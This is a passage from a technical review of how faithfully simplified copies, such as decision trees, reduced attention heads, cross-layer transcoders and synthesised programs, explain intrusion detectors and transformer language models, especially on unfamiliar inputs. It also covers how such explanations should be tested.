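*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee to improve the training data. The first trees showed a TTL shortcut. The researchers traced it to the campus network, where nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic had the same TTL. After they collected new data, the trees relied on another apparent shortcut, a setting for how much data a computer will accept at once. After one more round, they found no obvious shortcut. The trees helped by leading to better training data for the classifiers, which stayed in use.

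Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reported on nine models from eight publications, including the four described above, in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025). They judged none of the models credible, meaning able to work in new settings and understandable to humans. Several of Trustee's developers wrote this editorial, which was not peer reviewed, and their selection of models was informal. They acknowledge that a decision tree can't adequately mimic every model. Others have also applied Trustee to intrusion detectors, including Kumar and Thing (2024) and Fu (2026), whose bachelor's thesis covers networks inside vehicles.

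Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that a diagnosis of this kind depends on the classifier and explanation tool used. Their method, BiasSeeker, looks for shortcuts in the data without training a classifier. It measures how strongly each packet field is associated with the labels, and people then judge whether the strongest associations make sense. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied it to 19 data sets, including the one used for the VPN detector.

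This is a good way to check a data set before training, but it shows only which shortcuts are available, not which ones a trained network uses. It can also miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields. In exclusive or, for example, neither input alone is associated with the answer, but the two together determine it.

How researchers split their data also matters. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) points out that the split determines which hosts, sessions or other sources contribute traffic to both the training and test data. If a host appears in both, a network can score well by recognising the host.

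Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the worst results for Trustee in *IDSForge*. They trained an autoencoder on harmless traffic and gave each extraction method only harmless flows and the autoencoder's answers. Trustee's trees agreed with the autoencoder on 47% to 60% of test flows in three data sets, while another method reached 93% to 95%. This setting was unfavourable to Trustee because harmless flows contain few examples of what an autoencoder flags. When Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to Kitsune, they used equal numbers of normal and attack packets, and the unpruned tree had an R-squared of 0.99. The weakness still matters in practice because operators often have no recorded attacks to supply.

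Fu and colleagues conclude that the rules should be the detector. Their system trains a network on harmless traffic, turns what it has learned into ranges of permitted values, and flags any flow that fits none of them. The network plays no part in these decisions, so the explanation always matches the detector. Because the rules replace the network, they have to generalise. They achieved an F1 of at least 98.8% on six data sets, but the training and test flows came from the same recordings. One of the data sets was CIC-IDS-2017, on which the random forest had also scored almost perfectly before it missed all 1,000 new attacks.

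## Simplified copies of transformers on unfamiliar inputs

The random forest missed the new Heartbleed attacks because they differed from its training data. An explanation of a network can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, where it may no longer match the network's behaviour. Researchers have tested this on transformers, the type of network used in language models.

Most of the copies in these experiments are simplified networks, not rules, trees or automata. Researchers use them, like explanatory rule models, to work out how the original transformer reaches its answers, so the same standard of fidelity applies.

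### How attention works

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then updates the embeddings in two steps. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feedforward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. A language model uses the final embeddings to calculate how likely each possible next token is.

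An attention head, the unit that does the first step, computes three lists of numbers for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, it multiplies that position's query by the key of each position up to *t*, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

*aₜᵢ* = exp(*qₜ* · *kᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*qₜ* · *kⱼ*).

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by *aₜᵢ*. For example, three positions with scores of 3, 1 and 0 receive about 84%, 11% and 4% of the attention.

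### Copies of a bracket-matching model

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 200,000 sentences of nested brackets. The sentences used 20 types of bracket and were nested at most ten deep. They scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

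After "{ [ ]", the only closing bracket allowed is "}". A model can find it by tracking depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The depth here is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "{". The trained models, which had two layers with one attention head each, seemed to work in much this way. The first head helped to calculate the depth, and the second attended to the most recent opening bracket at the right depth.

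Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second head in three ways:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the directions in which the queries and keys vary most across 1,000 training sentences.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster, much as the older extraction methods grouped the hidden states of recurrent networks.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the position with the highest score, so the 84% in the example above becomes 100%. It requires no data.

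They compared the copies with the originals on test sets of 20,000 sentences each.

| Test sentences | Original's accuracy | Copies made by reduction or clustering | One-hot copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with different bracket types | Perfect | High agreement | High agreement |
| New structures, same maximum depth | Nearly perfect | Lower agreement, less accurate than the original | High agreement |
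| Nested up to 20 deep | About 75% | Lower agreement, less accurate than the original | Lower agreement, slightly more accurate than the original |

On familiar structures, a copy that kept only four of the 32 query and key dimensions gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time. A researcher who tested only these structures would conclude that four dimensions are enough to explain the head. On new structures, though, the copy often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. Anyone judging the model by the copy would therefore underestimate how well it generalises.

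This is probably because the simplification kept what stood out in the training sentences. Whether a bracket's depth is odd or even strongly affects the queries and keys, while its exact depth affects them less. The copies captured parity but lost some information about exact depth, so they tended to attend to brackets at the wrong depth but with the right parity. At shallow depths, an eight-dimensional copy reproduced the original's typical errors of attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. At depths of 11 and 12, deeper than any in training, the copy failed in cases where the original succeeded.

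The copy with one-hot attention erred the other way, overstating how well the model handles deep nesting. In very deep sentences, the original sometimes gave the right bracket more attention than any other but still made the wrong prediction, because other brackets also received some. If the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and three brackets of another type get 20% each, the original may predict the wrong type. The one-hot copy ignores those three brackets and closes the right one.

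The one-hot copy would be the better replacement for the original, since it was about as accurate or better on every test. As an explanation, it would make an auditor too confident in the original's handling of deep nesting. The reduced copies are flawed for both uses because they are less accurate than the original on unfamiliar sentences and misrepresent what it can do. Friedman and colleagues suggest that their results may also matter for the common practice of compressing language models to make them cheaper to run, which is a form of replacement.

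### Completing code in unfamiliar languages

The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman's group repeated the experiment with larger models that predict the next character of computer code. These models had four layers with four heads each and were trained on about 202,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The group tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time by dimensionality reduction and measured how often the copy's prediction matched the original's on characters the original predicted correctly.

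Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages than in Java, and the difference was statistically significant. Deeper nesting in Java did not noticeably affect agreement, possibly because the surrounding text in real code also indicates which bracket comes next.

Agreement fell slightly for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which the model can often predict from the characters just before them. It fell more for closing brackets, and most for names that had already appeared in the function. For those names, simplifying a single head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

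That head appears to be an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. The original relied more on the discarded dimensions in unfamiliar languages than in Java, so testing only on Java would underestimate their importance.

A further test used SCAN, a data set of simple instructions such as "turn thrice" that a model has to convert into commands. Fidelity held up when the instructions used a familiar verb in new combinations, but fell slightly when the command sequences were longer than any in training. All these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several at once might cause greater divergence.

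### Anthropic's replacement models

Researchers now build simplified copies of much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes one called a replacement model. Despite its name, it is meant to explain the original model rather than to be used in its place. It keeps the original's attention and replaces only the MLPs, whose individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. The new units, called features, more often correspond to a single concept, such as Copenhagen or a word that begins with D. Only a few features are active at any token.

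A second network, the cross-layer transcoder, learns these features as it is trained to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLPs. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at a time. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Small errors in early layers affect the inputs to later ones, so they can build up as the copy runs.

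Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% agreement only on prompts that the original answered correctly but with a probability below 80%. This excluded the easiest cases, where the original was confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. It also excluded wrong answers, so the figure doesn't show whether the copy reproduces the original's mistakes.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers run the original on it, record the difference between each MLP's output and the copy's reconstruction, and add that difference to the copy as a fixed error term. They also fix the copy's attention patterns at the original's values. The corrected copy's outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

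This match is not evidence that the copy works the same way as the original. Suppose one part of the original computes *x*² and the copy computes 3*x*. If *x* is 2, the original gives 4 and the copy gives 6, so an error term of −2 makes them equal. If *x* changes to 3 and the error term stays the same, the original gives 9, but the copy gives 3 × 3 − 2 = 7.

The researchers therefore changed some of the features and compared the effects in the corrected copy with those in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the copy's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off. The copy is therefore fairly reliable for individual steps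 but much less so for long chains of them.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original's, and so make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. In their example, the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for malicious software. When they traced the refusal back to the prompt, they found almost nothing but error terms there, so they could not tell what had caused it. The error terms made this gap visible. A copy without them would have given an answer with no sign that it was unreliable.

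The copy can also misrepresent the sequence of steps. A cross-layer feature can contribute to all later layers at once, so it may collapse a chain of steps into one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen features and Denmark features reinforcing each other, while the cross-layer version did not. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer version is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark". The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* reports the same fault in a toy model whose workings were known. The penalty on the number of active features encouraged the transcoder to rewrite a long chain as a sum of short ones.

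A closer internal match does not guarantee a closer match in behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) replaced the MLPs with a small selection of their own units plus a trained linear correction. This reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the models' token predictions closer to the originals. Some of what the transcoders captured therefore had no effect on the models' predictions.

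None of these copies could replace the original. The uncorrected copy matched the original's answer on only half of the test prompts, and the corrected one requires running the original to get its error terms.

### Rules and programs for attention heads

Circuit tracing takes the attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The simplified copy shows that this output depends on the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show how the model found the name, which was probably by looking for what had followed "Aunt".

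Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, address this gap with rules. They worked with GPT-2 small, an older language model, and described when a given feature of an attention head's output becomes active. The rules have three forms:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one item appears somewhere before another, as in "if a Canadian city comes before 'speaks', then promote 'English'".
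- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a certain item is present, such as "Montreal" in the same sentence.
- A counting rule depends on how often an item appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

To find skip-gram rules, the method uses the model's weights to select up to 10,000 promising pairs of items for each feature, then ranks them by their weights or by their estimated influence on the feature. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but they fitted less well in higher layers.

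Skip-gram rules can look right on most text and still be incomplete. One first-layer feature seemed to detect web addresses, because it became active when "://" came before "com". But the word "twitter" drew attention away from "://" and suppressed the feature. For features with such a distractor, between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched the skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, so a rule that ignores it could score well on a random sample of text. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distractor to the start of matching texts, the feature became weaker with each copy.

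Their fidelity test was fairly easy because, for each feature, it compared the texts that activated the feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it, leaving out borderline cases. The texts also came from the data used to train the feature detectors, so the scores do not show how the rules would perform under a distribution shift.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested their descriptions on a different kind of text. They showed a language model examples of where each attention head attended in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and asked it to write a short Python program that predicts the pattern. They then ran the original model with some of its heads replaced by programs.

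The programs worked reasonably well on those stories. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16%. In GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3B, replacing heads with the programs did less damage than deleting the same heads. Programs of the wrong type did far more damage than either, raising perplexity more than tenfold when they replaced only 5% to 10% of heads.

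Hayes and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar inputs using six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads with programs did not significantly lower the models' scores. This does not support their conclusion that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do, because deleting the heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Up to those points, the scores can't show that the programs are right. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that replacement and deletion are interchangeable for the most dispensable heads.

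They also measured accuracy rather than fidelity, and two models with equal scores may still answer individual questions differently. An unchanged score would support using the altered model, but it is weak evidence that the programs explain the original.

### Features on new kinds of text

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric account of why feature-based explanations lose fidelity. A model's internal states vary mostly in certain directions, and features learned from familiar text cover those directions. On a new kind of text, such as another language, the states may vary in other directions, which the features cover less well.

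Suppose the states have two dimensions and lie along a line on familiar text, and the features cover exactly that line. If new text turns the line by an angle *θ*, the features miss a fraction sin²*θ* of the states' squared length, which is 25% at 30 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees. Lim and colleagues define a "faithfulness gap" between the directions the features cover and those the model now uses, and prove that the avoidable loss grows in proportion to the square of this gap, within fixed limits.

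Their remedy uses unlabelled examples of the new text to rotate the features towards the new directions and then adjust them to fit. They report that, on several language models, this explains the model's behaviour at least as well as retraining on the new text does. The same inputs still activate the same features, but the features' contribution to the output changes, so their old descriptions may no longer apply. Because the method needs examples of the new text, it can repair an explanation after a shift but can't be used to predict beforehand that the explanation will fail.

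Some features work on unfamiliar inputs without any repair. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the older model Claude 3 Sonnet, found that features learned only from text also responded to images of the same things. The researchers hoped interpretability could help show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use, which would require explanations that hold on unfamiliar inputs. They called the image result very preliminary evidence.

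How well a feature carries over can also depend on whether it is used to detect what the model has registered or to explain what caused its answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined a feature that indicates whether a name has a certain role in a sentence. The feature still distinguished the relevant prompts perfectly after changes to their content and wording, but switching it off had less effect on the model's output for rephrased prompts.

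### What a fair test of an explanation needs

To find out how a code model will behave on PHP, a researcher needs to test the explanation on PHP, because good fidelity on new Java functions is not enough. A copy can also pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another, as the one-hot copy did when it matched its original on new bracket structures but not at greater depth. Friedman and colleagues compare this problem to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids and so could not reveal cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

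Including unfamiliar inputs in the data used to build the copy may help, but it would not solve the problem completely. A simplification that keeps only the strongest patterns can drop something the model represents weakly, such as the exact depth of a bracket, even when the right answer depends on it.

Researchers should also report fidelity separately for the model's right and wrong answers. The bracket models were right about 75% of the time on deep sentences, so a copy that always chose the correct bracket would have a fidelity of 75% and reproduce none of the errors. Another copy might agree with the model on 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which also gives 75% overall, but only this copy would help an auditor see where the model fails. In the code experiments, the copies agreed with the original model less often where it was wrong, so results for correct predictions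 alone made them look more faithful than they were.

A copy can match a network's outputs, even its errors, and still work differently inside. Researchers can check for this by changing an internal part of the network, such as a feature or an attention head, and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A company that only wants to replace the network does not need this test if the replacement is accurate on the inputs it will receive.

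These interventions can also mislead. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that setting a head's output to zero can push a deep model's internal values to four or five times their normal size. This state never occurs in ordinary use, so a failure there may have little to do with the head's usual role. Replacing the output with its average value reduces the problem, but on unusual inputs even the average may be far from anything the head would normally produce.
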